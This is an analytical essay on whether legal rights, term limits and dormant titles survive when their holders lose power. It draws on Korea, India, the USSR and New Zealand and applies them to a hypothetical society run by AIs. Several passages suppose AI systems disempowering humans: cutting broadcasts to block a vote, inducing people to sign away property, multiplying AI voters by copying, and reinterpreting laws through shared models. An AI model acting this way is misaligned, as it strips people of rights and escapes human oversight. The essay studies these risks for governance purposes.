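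Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, describes lawmakers breaking through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police to reach the chamber, some by climbing the fence. Thousands of people gathered outside, and staff piled furniture against the doors. At about one in the morning, all 190 members who had got in voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave in about three and a half hours later.

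The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote. Special forces broke windows and entered the building, and their commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. But the soldiers did not fire, and many moved slowly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

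The courts have since punished the breach heavily. In the main case, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports the court's finding that he sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

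In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, now final, against Yoon for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation to hide this, and using his security service to resist arrest. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December an appeal court reduced another of his sentences from 30 years. In that case, prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

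Judges have found it harder to decide exactly who broke which rule. In November the Supreme Court overturned the 15-year sentence of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, and ordered a retrial. It held that Han took part in the insurrection when he pressed ministers to sign the decree, but not when he suggested a cabinet meeting beforehand (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026). Another court cleared Yoon of perjury over his claim that he had meant to hold that meeting. It thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial*, 2026).

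Yoon still says that he acted within his powers, because an opposition that kept impeaching officials had created a crisis. Many of his supporters agree, and in January 2025 a crowd of them attacked a court in Seoul. But on the night of the declaration, nobody had to decide what a "similar national emergency" is. Lawmakers needed 151 votes to demand an end to martial law, and the soldiers had to decide how hard to try to prevent the vote.

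This is the best recent evidence for Weingast's view, but it comes from case 1, where people can still do serious harm. The vote depended on human soldiers who hesitated and on broadcasts that told people where to go. Han had discussed cutting off electricity and water to some media outlets. In the example society, AI systems run the power stations and operate the army, so a system trying to stop such a vote could black out the broadcasters and close the building before the first lawmaker arrived. Everyone who heard about the breach would still recognise it, but fewer people might hear about it.

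### Presidents who stay without breaking the rule

Most rulers who want to escape a limit are more careful than Yoon. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their term limits tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

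No president in the 60 attempts ignored the constitution outright. About two-thirds tried to amend it. Others adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, postponed the election or installed a loyal successor. The Russian constitution barred only a third consecutive term in 2008, so Vladimir Putin installed a loyal successor and became prime minister. He returned as president in 2012.

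About a third of presidents' attempts to get past their term limits failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Courts seldom stopped a president. The main exception was in Colombia in 2010, when the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe run again. If a third of presidents try and a third of those fail, about 22 per cent of presidents who reach their limit get past it. The other 78 per cent leave, though many would have left even without a limit.

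President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso evaded a term limit for years but was eventually forced from office over it. He took power in a coup in 1987. In 1997 his parliament removed the constitution's two-term limit. It restored the limit in 2000, after mass protests over the killing of a journalist, but in 2005 the constitutional court ruled that the restored limit did not apply to the terms he had already served. He won two more elections.

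In October 2014 Compaoré asked parliament to raise the limit so he could run again. Huge crowds marched in the capital, Ouagadougou, and on 30 October, the day of the vote, protesters stormed the parliament building and set it on fire. Soldiers shot and killed some protesters. Compaoré resigned the next day and fled to Côte d'Ivoire.

The 2005 court ruling gave people a legal argument to dispute, but in 2014 they knew when and where the vote would take place and could still prevent it. He had also ruled for 27 years by then, so many people may have had enough. The uprising enforced the limit on one president but did not make the constitution secure, and soldiers overthrew the government twice in 2022.

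### Whether numbers do better than vague words

These cases suggest that a number protects a right better than a general phrase does, at least against open defiance. "Two terms" and "a majority of all members" leave little room for argument about whether someone has complied. The sixty presidents who wanted to stay all took the trouble to get around the limit instead of openly defying it. But a government that ignores a right to free expression can always say that it is protecting public order, and its critics must first agree that it is not.

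Nobody has compared similar countries that wrote the same right in numerical and in vague terms, so other differences between countries could explain the evidence. Countries with firm term limits may also have stronger opposition parties. Many rights are also hard to state in numbers. A constitution cannot define a fair trial with a number, but it can set numerical limits for parts of one. Germany's Basic Law, for example, requires the police to bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of a crime before a judge by the end of the next day.

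A precise limit also shifts the dispute to the people who can change or interpret the number. Honduras had one of the world's strictest presidential term limits. Its constitution banned re-election, forbade amending the ban, and removed from office any official who proposed lifting it. In 2015 Supreme Court judges declared the ban inapplicable, although its text had not changed, and in 2017 President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term.

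A president who wants to stay in office past a term limit has to do something, such as amend, reinterpret or ignore the limit. People's rights could lose their value without anyone doing any of these things, and even if people did act, every step could be lawful.

### Growing richer while owning less

Suppose the retired teacher's fortune grows by 5 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years she is about 2.7 times as rich, but the economy is 190 times as large, so her share of it is about 1.4 per cent of what it was. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Her dividend rises every year, so she has nothing to protest about in any of them.

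She loses in absolute terms on goods in fixed supply. If the price of building land rose as fast as the economy, her larger fortune would buy only 1.4 per cent as much land as before. If the price of energy rose as fast, she might be unable to heat her house.

The obvious remedy is to own a share of everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one such future, in which AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone can have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. Shares of wealth would then stay roughly where they were when the transition ended.

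Beren doubts that people could invest in everything. Most growth in an industrial revolution comes from new companies, and outsiders often cannot buy into them. Some early factory owners started with a small loan and then reinvested their profits, so they never had to sell a stake to landowners. AI-run companies could do the same.

To capture all the growth, human owners would also have to charge every AI the most it would pay to use their capital. Feudal landlords came close to this because they knew what a field would yield. They knew much less about what a factory would earn, so factory owners kept what the landlords failed to charge. Beren argues that even small losses to newcomers compound, and he thinks existing owners probably get less than half of new value today. The table shows what the original owners keep if a fixed proportion of the new value goes to newcomers in each round of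 growth.

| Leak in each round | Share kept after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | less than 0.001% |

A leak of 1 per cent per round would halve the owners' share in 69 rounds, so the speed of the loss depends on the size of the leak and the length of each round. Beren expects faster growth to shorten the rounds. Equal returns would not fully protect the teacher's share either, because she lives on her dividends. If her investments earned 30 per cent a year, the rest of the economy grew at the same rate, and she spent 5 percentage points of her return each year, she would have 46 per cent of her original share after 20 years.

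A more precisely written right could make a breach easier to notice. A constitution might guarantee that humans together receive at least 10 per cent of national income, and require an official figure on the same day every year. A figure of 9.8 per cent would then show a breach on a known date. But whoever compiled the figure would depend on company accounts, all of which AI systems keep in the example society. Human auditors, or auditors run by AIs that gain nothing from a low figure, would need access to those accounts and the skill to check them.

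There would also be more to gain from breaking such a guarantee. Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of wealth, of which humans own 90. After 20 years at the earlier growth rates, humans own 239 units out of about 19,000. A constitutional right to 10 per cent of all wealth would then be worth about 1,900 units. That is about eight times as much as the property humans own, and the gain from breaking the right, G, would be about eight times as large too.

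Beren also thinks people could lose practical control long before they lost ownership. Shareholders usually intervene only to stop the worst abuses, because managers know far more about a company and have more reason to follow it closely. A yearly figure for wealth or income would not show this loss.

### Signing a right away

In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen argues that an AI that respected property in name could still get people to sign it all away in a legally binding contract. People would not be remotely equal trading partners for it. A contract is normally valid if both sides agree to it freely and understand its terms, and the AI could make sure that the written record showed both.

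Even the total loss would be hard to recognise as a wrong. If 5 per cent of the remaining owners signed away their shares each year, 36 per cent would still own theirs after 20 years. Each of the others would have a signed contract and probably some money. An outsider who objected would have to argue that adults should not be free to sell their own shares.

A similar problem arose under the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided Native tribes' land into individual plots that the federal government was to hold in trust for 25 years so that the owners could not sell. In 1906 Congress let officials end the protection early for owners they judged competent. By 1934 Native owners had lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of the land in individual plots, mostly through sales and unpaid taxes. Many of the sales resulted from fraud or debt, but each had its own paperwork, and buyers could treat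 it as a private matter.

The strongest wording would bar people from selling the right. Most democracies already do this with votes, and nobody can legally sell herself into slavery. If the constitution made a basic holding of land or shares inalienable, any transfer of it in the register would be plainly void, and a clerk or a rival AI that checked the register could report the breach. Exceptions would weaken this protection. Under the Dawes Act, Native Americans lost more land once officials could exempt allotments from the ban on sale.

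If the teacher had to keep her electricity shares forever, she could not move her money into the newer companies where most of the growth was, and dilution would shrink her share faster. A rule could let her exchange the shares for others of equal value, but somebody would have to decide what counts as equal, and she probably could not check that decision herself. Limits on the speed of sales would be easier to police, such as a yearly cap on how much one person can sell, or a month-long waiting period in which she can change her mind. A waiting period helps only if she can use it to get advice from someone other than the buyer.

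### Voting a right away

Two-thirds of the presidents in the study by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues tried amendment, and powerful AIs might prefer it for the same reason, since a lawful amendment gives people no breach to resist.

The easiest route would be for AIs to get the vote. Salib and Goldstein propose only rights to trade, own property and sue, but AIs with property might later ask for representation. The example society has ten million people, and AI voters could quickly outnumber them because software can copy itself. One million AIs would become 16 million after doubling four times. They could then elect a parliament and change whatever an ordinary majority can change.

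AIs in power could deprive humans of their land without passing a law against humans. Suppose parliament set a yearly tax of 8 per cent of the value of all land. A human whose land earned 5 per cent of its value would have to sell some of it each year to pay the rest, and after 20 years would have about 54 per cent left. An AI running a factory that earned 30 per cent on the same kind of land could easily pay. The law would be public and would apply equally to humans and AIs. On Assadi's reasoning, AIs that hoped to live on savings one day would vote against such a tax, but those that expected to stay productive would have no reason to.

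Constitutions can make lawful change slower and easier to see. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so opponents have a known date to campaign towards. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. Constitutions can also set numerical limits on tax. Since 1978 California has capped the basic property tax at 1 per cent of a home's assessed value and limited how fast that value can rise, and politicians have been wary of touching the cap ever since. But California's homeowners vote in large numbers and can punish politicians who try to change it.

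For this kind of loss, the most important line may be who can vote. Giving AIs the vote would happen on a specific date, and anyone could recognise it. But it might also look fair, particularly if the AIs seemed conscious and paid most of the taxes, and the people who would have to resist it might vote for it. They would have to be alert before the change, because afterwards a majority could lawfully approve further losses.

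Beren expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks the long growth of welfare states makes it quite likely that people outside the economy would receive a good deal of its surplus. That depends on voting power staying with the people who hold it now.

### Keeping the words and changing what they mean

The teacher's right could also stay unchanged while the AIs that apply it came to interpret it differently. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) examines this possibility as part of a study of AIs that write, interpret and enforce law. Its early examples include a Brazilian city that passed a law in 2023 that ChatGPT had drafted, and some American federal judges who have used AI to research and draft their opinions.

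An AI that helps make or enforce the rules that apply to it could make them lenient. Kolt's example is an AI that drafts loose cryptocurrency rules, or enforces the existing ones less strictly, because it wants to trade. In the example society, the system that manages the electricity company might classify its payments to shareholders as discretionary, and the system that handles complaints might accept this even if the two had not colluded.

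The second system could agree because it was built the same way. Kolt expects most legal AIs to rest on a handful of underlying models, so the drafter of a law and the judge who applies it may reason in similar ways. Suppose a drafting system misreads the teacher's right in 1 case in 100. If an independent appeal court catches nine in ten of these mistakes, 1 case in 1,000 still goes wrong. If the court runs on the same model and shares the mistake, it catches none, and the figure stays at 1 in 100. The cases would also all go wrong in the same direction, and each judgment would cite others that agreed with it.

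Kolt describes four ways in which very capable AIs could damage the rule of law without breaking any particular law:

- They could change rules faster than people can learn them.
- They could reason in ways that nobody else can follow.
- They could set standards that no human can meet, such as a duty to guard against an enormous number of risks.
- They could use rules that adapt in real time, so that no general public rule exists at all.

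Hadfield and Weingast think a boycott needs almost the opposite qualities. If the rules change hourly, Anna cannot tell whether the ruler has robbed her, and neither can Beth.

People often find out what a right still means by testing it, sometimes by deliberately breaking a rule and taking the case to court. Kolt worries about AIs that detect and penalise even the smallest infringement, since they could punish a challenger before any judge heard the case. Protesters in Seoul and Ouagadougou also broke rules, and such a system would have had a lawful reason to stop each of them on the way.

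The strongest reply is that courts have faced such problems before. As Kolt points out, companies and governments have long had more power than any individual, and companies have helped to shape the laws that bind them. Courts have coped with mixed success. AI might also make the law more consistent, and a system that explained each judgment in plain words could leave the teacher better informed than most litigants are now. But a company's lawyers still have to persuade a judge who doesn't work for the company and whose reasoning other lawyers can follow.

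A fixed payment on a fixed date is harder to reinterpret than a vague promise, though the courts of Honduras show that a determined interpreter can get around any wording. Rules about interpretation may help more. A constitution could require that any change to a listed right be published a year before it takes effect, that the official text be short enough for a citizen to read, and that a jury of people drawn by lot have the final say on what it means. People could then watch for a breach of any of these rules, such as an unpublished rule or a court's refusal to call a jury.

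Other AIs could do some of the monitoring, and Kolt discusses using some systems to check whether others obey the law. The checkers would need to come from different developers and use different models, or they would share the errors they were looking for. People would still have to understand the checkers' reports. In the example society, human judges sign judgments that AI systems write, so the country would have to keep training lawyers who could understand a judgment without help from the system that wrote it, even though it no longer needed them for anything else.

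## How long titles have outlasted power, and when they regained force

Writers who expect powerless people to lose their rights seldom say how long that would take. History gives a rough idea, because many titles have outlasted their holders' power. In three of the eight cases below, someone more powerful eventually discarded the title, and in the other five it came back into use.

| Title | When its holders lost real power | How long the form then lasted | What happened | Who backed the change |
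|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian kings of the Franks | By 687 | 64 years | Pippin the Short deposed the last king in 751 | Frankish nobles and the pope |
| Indian princes' guaranteed incomes | 1947–50 | About 22 years | Parliament abolished them in 1971 | The Congress Party, then nearly every party |
| British hereditary peers' seats | 1911 | 88 years for most, 115 for the last 92 | Parliament removed most in 1999 and the rest in 2026 | Labour governments |
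| Rule by Japan's emperors | About 1185 | Almost 700 years | Rebels restored imperial rule in 1868 | The armies of two regional lords |
| Italian king's right to dismiss the prime minister | About 1925 | 18 years | Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Mussolini in 1943 | Army leaders and senior Fascists |
| Spanish king's command of the army | 1978 | 2 years | Juan Carlos ordered officers to oppose a coup in 1981 | Most regional commanders |
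| Soviet republics' right to secede | 1922 | 69 years | The republics became independent in 1991 | Their own parliaments and Russia's president |
| Treaty of Waitangi | 1860s | About 110 years | New Zealand gave it some legal force from 1975 | The Labour Party, then the courts |

The starting dates are judgements, because power usually fades over years. Even so, the titles clearly outlasted it by very different lengths of time, and those that regained force had not been dormant for noticeably shorter periods than those that disappeared.

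The Merovingian kings kept their throne while officials called mayors of the palace ran the kingdom. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald tried to make his own son king, by the usual account, and rival nobles had him killed. Charles Martel, a later mayor, ruled without any king for his last four years, but his sons faced revolts and put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743. Eight years later one of the sons, Pippin, asked the pope whether a man without power should be king. The pope said no, and Pippin sent Childeric to a monastery. The mayors had needed a Merovingian king while their position was weak, and they removed him once the pope offered them another source of authority.

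Britain's hereditary peers lost their veto over most laws in 1911 but kept their seats in the House of Lords. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of them but let 92 stay for the time being to avoid an aristocrats' rebellion, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. The House of Lords Library dates the law that removed the rest to March 2026, and they left at the end of April. The government still had to make a deal under which some members could return as life peers. Cowan (2026), in *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*, mentions 15 Conservative hereditary peers in that deal. The peers could still delay other bills, so ministers had a reason to compromise.

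### A guaranteed income for 284 princes

The Indian princes are the closest match to the people of the example society, because they gave up power in return for a guaranteed income. When India became independent in 1947, 562 states under hereditary rulers covered 48 per cent of its territory. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible, persuaded the rulers to hand them over. Vollmer (1975), in *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen*, describes his method as a mixture of threats, backed by the Indian army, and inducements. The rulers of larger states could keep their titles and tax exemptions and would receive a yearly payment called a privy purse. The 284 purses cost the government 58 million rupees a year, of which the Maharaja of Mysore received 2.6 million and one minor raja 2,400.

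These rights were very precise. Article 291 of the constitution required the government to pay the agreed sums, free of income tax, out of a central fund, and Parliament did not vote on them each year. In 1949 Patel told the assembly drafting the constitution that failing to pay would be "a breach of faith". He said the princes had already done their part by giving up their states. The Supreme Court of India's *Raghunatharao Ganpatrao Vs. Union of India* (1993) quotes the speech at length.

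The finance ministry paid the purses every quarter for almost twenty years with little controversy. By 1967 Patel and the first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, were dead, and the left wing of the ruling Congress Party wanted to abolish the purses. Ankit (2022), in *'The Indian Maharaja under check…'*, treats the abolition as part of a wider generational change. Congress may also have had a more immediate motive, since several rulers had joined the opposition Swatantra Party, which beat a number of Congress candidates in the 1967 election (Geographic Insights).

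In 1970 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi brought an amendment to Parliament to end the privy purses, the payments India made to its princely rulers. It passed the lower house but fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in the upper house, 149 to 75. Papers Past's *Defeat Annoys Mrs Gandhi*, a Reuters report, says she suspended seven of her own members for defying the party, all of whom received purses or depended on someone who did. Her cabinet met within hours, and on its advice the president withdrew his recognition of every ruler in the country, which stopped the payments at once.

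This was an obvious breach, and people treated it as one. Newspapers that sympathised with Gandhi's aims accused her of bypassing Parliament. India's cricket captain, himself a prince, suggested that she take over the team, since she could overrule any decision that went against her. Five rulers sued. In December 1970 J. C. Shah, writing for seven of the eleven judges, held that the president could not use a power to recognise rulers in order to abolish them (Shah (1970), *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*). Two more judges agreed in separate opinions. The court also held that the purses were property, and the government resumed payment.

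The princes kept their purses for one more year. Gandhi called an election and won a large majority in March 1971. Vollmer writes that her party kept quiet about the purses during the campaign because it needed local princes' goodwill in many districts, though she later told Parliament that she had put the issue to the voters. Parliament first passed an amendment confirming that it could change any part of the constitution. In December it abolished the purses without compensation, by 381 votes to 6 in the lower house and 167 to 7 in the upper. The Jana Sangh, a party that had opposed abolition a year earlier, voted for it.

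In *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), a debate in India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, T. Chengalvaroyan defended the bill against the argument that breaking one promise would endanger every other. His critics asked what else India would repudiate, perhaps its loans or its pensions. He answered that a treaty binds only while the conditions under which it was signed continue, and that India had changed. Anyone with enough power can give that answer. An AI government could say that people had acquired their shares and vetoes in a world that no longer existed.

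Dahyabhai Patel, whose father had made the bargain as a minister, opposed the bill. He recalled that a minister had insisted on honouring an international commitment over the border region of Kutch, but had called the promise to the princes a different matter because it was internal. A foreign government could react to a breach (P among the four costs), but the princes had nobody comparable on their side.

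The purses were also cheap. Patel called them a pittance beside the losses of state-owned companies, and under the agreements each purse shrank when an heir inherited it. Their low cost did not protect them, because the gain from the breach (G) was mostly political. Abolishing the purses showed voters that Gandhi was serious about equality, and the princes' wealth made them a good target. The Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) gives as its reason that the privileges were "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes", which is also true of the retired teacher's dividend.

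The critics' warning was partly right. In 1978 Parliament removed property from the list of fundamental rights, though under a different government and for several reasons. India went on paying its loans and pensions. In 1993 the Supreme Court of India upheld the abolition of the princes' privy purses, ruling that it could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one and that the state could revoke such a guarantee in the public interest.

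The princes did keep their private property, including palaces, land and shares, which they owned under the same general law as other citizens. Taxes and limits on landholding reduced these holdings over time. Only the princes held purses, so Parliament could abolish them without taking anything from anyone else. This fits Grace's advice that weak people should share their legal rights with the strong.

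### The Soviet republics' right to leave

From 1924 onwards, the Soviet Union's constitutions gave each republic the right to secede. In 1936 Stalin opposed deleting the article, saying that the union was voluntary and that no republic wanted to leave. Relying on this right was dangerous. In 1961 a Soviet court sentenced the Ukrainian lawyer Levko Lukianenko to death for organising a group that planned to campaign for secession, though he pointed out that the constitution allowed it. His sentence was commuted to 15 years, which he served.

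The right to secede began to matter when Mikhail Gorbachev allowed competitive elections. In 1990 voters chose republican parliaments that did not simply take orders from Moscow, and Lithuania's declared independence on 11 March. Gorbachev's government could hardly deny that the right existed, so three weeks later it passed a law on how to use it. The *Law on Secession from the USSR*, as reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, required two-thirds of all eligible residents to vote to leave. With a turnout of 80 per cent, that meant 83 per cent of those voting. A transition of up to five years would follow, and in its final year a tenth of the voters could force a second referendum with the same threshold.

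Estonia and Latvia held independence votes on 3 March 1991, two weeks before Gorbachev's referendum on preserving the union. The Helsinki Commission's *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991) described Gorbachev's referendum as an attempt to use democratic methods to undermine the results of democracy. About three-quarters of voters in Latvia and Estonia chose independence. They made up roughly 64 per cent of eligible voters in each republic, so both votes would have narrowly failed under the Soviet secession law.

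The Baltic governments refused to use that law anyway. They argued that the Soviet Union had annexed their countries illegally in 1940, so they had never joined and had no need to secede. The United States had never recognised the annexation, and Baltic diplomats had kept working there for fifty years on behalf of governments that no longer existed. The Baltic states had two dormant titles, the right to secede and their statehood from before 1940, and chose the one that suited them better.

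A coup by hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Ukraine declared independence on 24 August in a text that Lukianenko had drafted. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union over, claiming the authority to do so because their republics had helped found it in 1922. Only Armenia tried to follow the Soviet law on secession.

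So the republics did not follow the legal procedure for using their constitutional right to leave. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, wanted Gorbachev's power, and the leaders of the other republics already controlled parliaments, ministries and budgets. But the old constitution seems to have influenced who could leave. It gave the right to secede to the 15 union republics and withheld it from the autonomous republics inside them. Tatarstan, an autonomous republic in Russia, had more than twice as many people as Estonia, a union republic, but it settled for a treaty with Moscow while Estonia became a state. Chechnya, another autonomous republic, declared independence in 1991, but almost no foreign government recognised it, and Russia later fought two wars to get it back.

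Schelling's idea of focal points would predict this, since everybody already knew where the old boundaries ran. The comparison isn't clean, because the union republics also had stronger institutions than the autonomous ones, and Yeltsin had no reason to break up Russia itself. Still, the map would probably look different today if the constitution had drawn the line elsewhere.

### From "simple nullity" to settlements

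In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text guaranteed the chiefs their lands and gave the Crown sovereignty, but the Māori text gave the Crown a lesser power of government. Settlers outnumbered Māori within about twenty years, and after the wars of the 1860s the colonial government confiscated large areas of land.

In 1848 the Ngāti Toa people gave land at Whitireia, near Porirua, to the Anglican Church on the understanding that it would build a school for Māori children, but the church never did. Wiremu Parata, a Ngāti Toa leader, sued the Bishop of Wellington to get the land back, and in 1877 Chief Justice James Prendergast dismissed his case. NZHistory's *The Chief Justice declares that the Treaty of Waitangi is worthless* explains that Prendergast thought the courts could not consider claims based on native title. He called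 the treaty worthless because a civilised nation had signed it with "a group of savages". But in the passage printed in Auckland University Press's *A Simple Nullity?*, he calls the treaty a nullity only "so far" as it claimed to cede sovereignty, which is a narrower claim than the one he is famous for. Morris argues in *James Prendergast and the Treaty of Waitangi* that most later critics have failed to consider Prendergast as a man of his times.

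The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, disagreed with Prendergast but could do little about it. Between 1901 and 1903 it ruled that the colony's courts could consider Māori customary title. Singh's *The Clash Over Māori Rights* recounts that New Zealand's judges protested furiously. In 1909 the colony's parliament passed a law that stopped Māori from enforcing such title against the Crown.

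Māori kept citing the treaty anyway, sending petitions and delegations to London and holding their own assemblies. The colony had also given them four reserved seats in its parliament in 1867, a form of power that the Indian princes lacked after 1971. In April 1936 the Rātana movement, a Māori church with a political wing, allied with the Labour Party, and by 1943 the alliance held all four seats. At times Labour could not have governed without those seats.

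The alliance still took almost forty years to restore the treaty to law. Many Māori had moved to the cities by then, and a younger generation was protesting against the continuing loss of land. In 1975 a Labour government passed an act, sponsored by its Māori affairs minister Matiu Rata, that set up the Waitangi Tribunal. Three days later thousands of people arrived at Parliament after marching the length of the North Island. The Tribunal could only make recommendations, and only about the Crown's conduct from 1975 onwards.

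The treaty gradually gained more force. In 1985 another Labour government let the Tribunal examine claims going back to 1840. A 1986 law on state-owned companies barred the Crown from acting against the treaty's principles. The Māori Council went to court when the government prepared to transfer land to those companies, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal made the government agree on safeguards first. Settlements followed. Ngāi Tahu, a tribe that once owned most of the South Island, received 170 million New Zealand dollars in 1998, far less than its own estimate of what it had lost.

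Prendergast's view that the treaty has no force of its own has partly survived, because the treaty still depends on laws that an ordinary majority can repeal. A bill to redefine its principles reached Parliament in 2024 and failed in 2025 by 112 votes to 11, after one of the largest protests in the country's history.

The treaty also cannot explain everything, since Australia's High Court recognised native title in 1992 even though settlers there had signed no comparable treaty. Courts in several countries were becoming more sympathetic to Indigenous claims at the time. The treaty probably helped Māori by giving them a fixed date, named parties and a text to argue from.

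### Who gave each title its force

Soviet and New Zealand history suggest that a dormant title regains force when someone who already has power wants to use that title. The three royal cases are consistent with this.

Japan's emperors had reigned in Kyoto for centuries while military rulers, the shoguns, governed. In January 1868 troops from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that wanted to overthrow the last shogun, seized the palace gates and announced that the 15-year-old emperor had resumed his rule. Their armies then won a civil war in his name. The emperor gained enormous prestige, but men from those domains made most of the decisions.

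Victor Emmanuel III had never lost the legal right to dismiss Mussolini as prime minister, but he did not use it while Mussolini was strong. In July 1943, two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily, 19 members of the Fascist Grand Council voted to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. Army leaders had already planned Mussolini's arrest. The king dismissed him the day after the vote, and police officers loyal to the king took him away in an ambulance.

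Spain is a less clear case. On the night of 23 February 1981, civil guards held the country's parliament at gunpoint and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the other regional commanders, some of whom were undecided, then appeared on television in uniform to order the army to defend the constitution. His order seems to have affected what the undecided commanders did, and the broadcast let each of them know that the others had heard it. But he had more than his title to rely on. Many officers were loyal to him because Franco had chosen him as his successor, and he had trained alongside some of them.

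In December 1967 another king, Constantine II of Greece, tried much the same thing and failed. He called on the army to overthrow the officers who had seized power that April. His generals were loyal, but younger officers arrested them, and he fled to Rome within a day. His legal claim was at least as good as Juan Carlos's, but the officers loyal to him did not control the troops.

In all five revivals, an army, a court or a party with its own power acted on the title. The test is weaker than it looks, because someone can nearly always find a powerful backer after the fact. The test would be more convincing if historians could say in advance which titles had such backers. Nobody has tried this systematically.

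### The cases that people forget

These eight cases are not a random sample. Historians have little to write about when a title quietly disappears a few years after its holder loses power, but an emperor's return after seven centuries is well known. Suppose 100 groups kept a title after losing power and 5 of the titles revived. If people remember all 5 revivals but only 10 of the other 95 cases, a third of the remembered cases will be revivals, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

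Only about half of India's 562 princes received purses. The other 278 ruled smaller states, some of just a few villages, and became landowners instead. Vollmer notes that the government then took their land when it abolished that kind of landholding. Most accounts of the princes concern the purses, which lasted for more than twenty years, so people remember the group that did better.

Bias can run the other way too. Writers who expect the strong to discard legal forms that no longer have power behind them pick dramatic breaches, such as Cherokee removal, and rarely mention the many forms that nobody has bothered to end. An English village, for example, may still have a lord of the manor whose title gives him no authority over the villagers. A fair estimate would need to list titles as of the time their holders lost power, then track what happened to each one, including those that quietly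 disappeared.

### What a dormant title is worth

These cases suggest that the best argument for keeping a right that its holder can't enforce is that the holder may be able to use it later. A group that gains power, or finds a powerful ally, can then claim a right that already exists instead of inventing one. The Baltic diplomats did this in 1991. Keeping such a right takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even if the holder will probably never use it.

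The value of a title that has lost its power depends on whether a powerful group revives it before someone abolishes it. Suppose that in any decade the chance of revival is 10 per cent and the chance of abolition is 20 per cent. The title is then revived one time in three. If AI systems became so dominant that the chance of revival fell to 1 per cent a decade, it would be revived about one time in 21.

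The two chances are connected, though, because rulers have a reason to remove titles that rivals could use against them. The Indian princes were safe while they were only costly and ceremonial, but they became a target after some of them helped an opposition party win seats. With his secession law, Gorbachev tried to make a dormant right unusable just when it had become useful. In the example society, parliament's veto over armed force would be at risk for the same reason.

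In case 2, where many AIs share power, an AI might revive the veto for its own purposes. If a rival were about to take control of the army, the AI could appeal to parliament as the lawful authority, much as Satsuma and Chōshū appealed to the emperor. Other AIs that were unsure which side to join might choose parliament's. People could then regain some influence, at least while the winning side needed their approval. But the emperor's allies went on governing in his name, and the winning AIs might treat parliament the same way.

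### Rulers who needed human followers

All these rulers and their rivals were human and, like Myerson's leader, needed other people to carry out their decisions. Police officers arrested Mussolini, Soviet soldiers held back from attacking the Russian parliament, and Spanish commanders had to choose whose orders to follow. These officers, soldiers and commanders had grown up with the titles and could feel bound by them, as an army of machines might not.

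The people who lost a title usually kept some other form of power. Māori worked in the same factories as other New Zealanders and voted in the same elections, which gave the Labour Party a continuing reason to listen to them. Many also had relatives who were not Māori. Humans who no longer worked, fought or voted to any effect could not count on AIs having a similar reason to listen to them.

The Indian princes lost their privy purses but remained citizens of a democracy. Madhavrao Scindia, the named petitioner in the 1970 case, won a seat in Parliament the following year. He later joined the Congress Party and became railways minister in a government led by Indira Gandhi's son. If AIs abolished the retired teacher's dividend, she would have no comparable career open to her.

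## Whether present AI systems treat human rules as binding

The retired teacher's last defence is that the AI system holding her money might be unwilling to keep it. The earlier example set U, the stronger party's own unwillingness to breach, at only 1 against a gain of 10. Human rulers' unwillingness comes from upbringing and conscience, and their subjects can do little to increase it. But AI companies decide how to train their systems, so U is the deterrent to breach that people have the best chance of strengthening on purpose while they still hold power.

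### Carrying property forward in a specification

AI companies publish documents, often called specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Scott Alexander's reply to Lermen relies on this practice. He accepts that if companies fail to align a superintelligence, nobody will own anything. If they succeed, they might produce an AI devoted to the general good, which could redistribute all wealth. But Alexander thinks such an AI is very hard to build and that companies are not working towards one.

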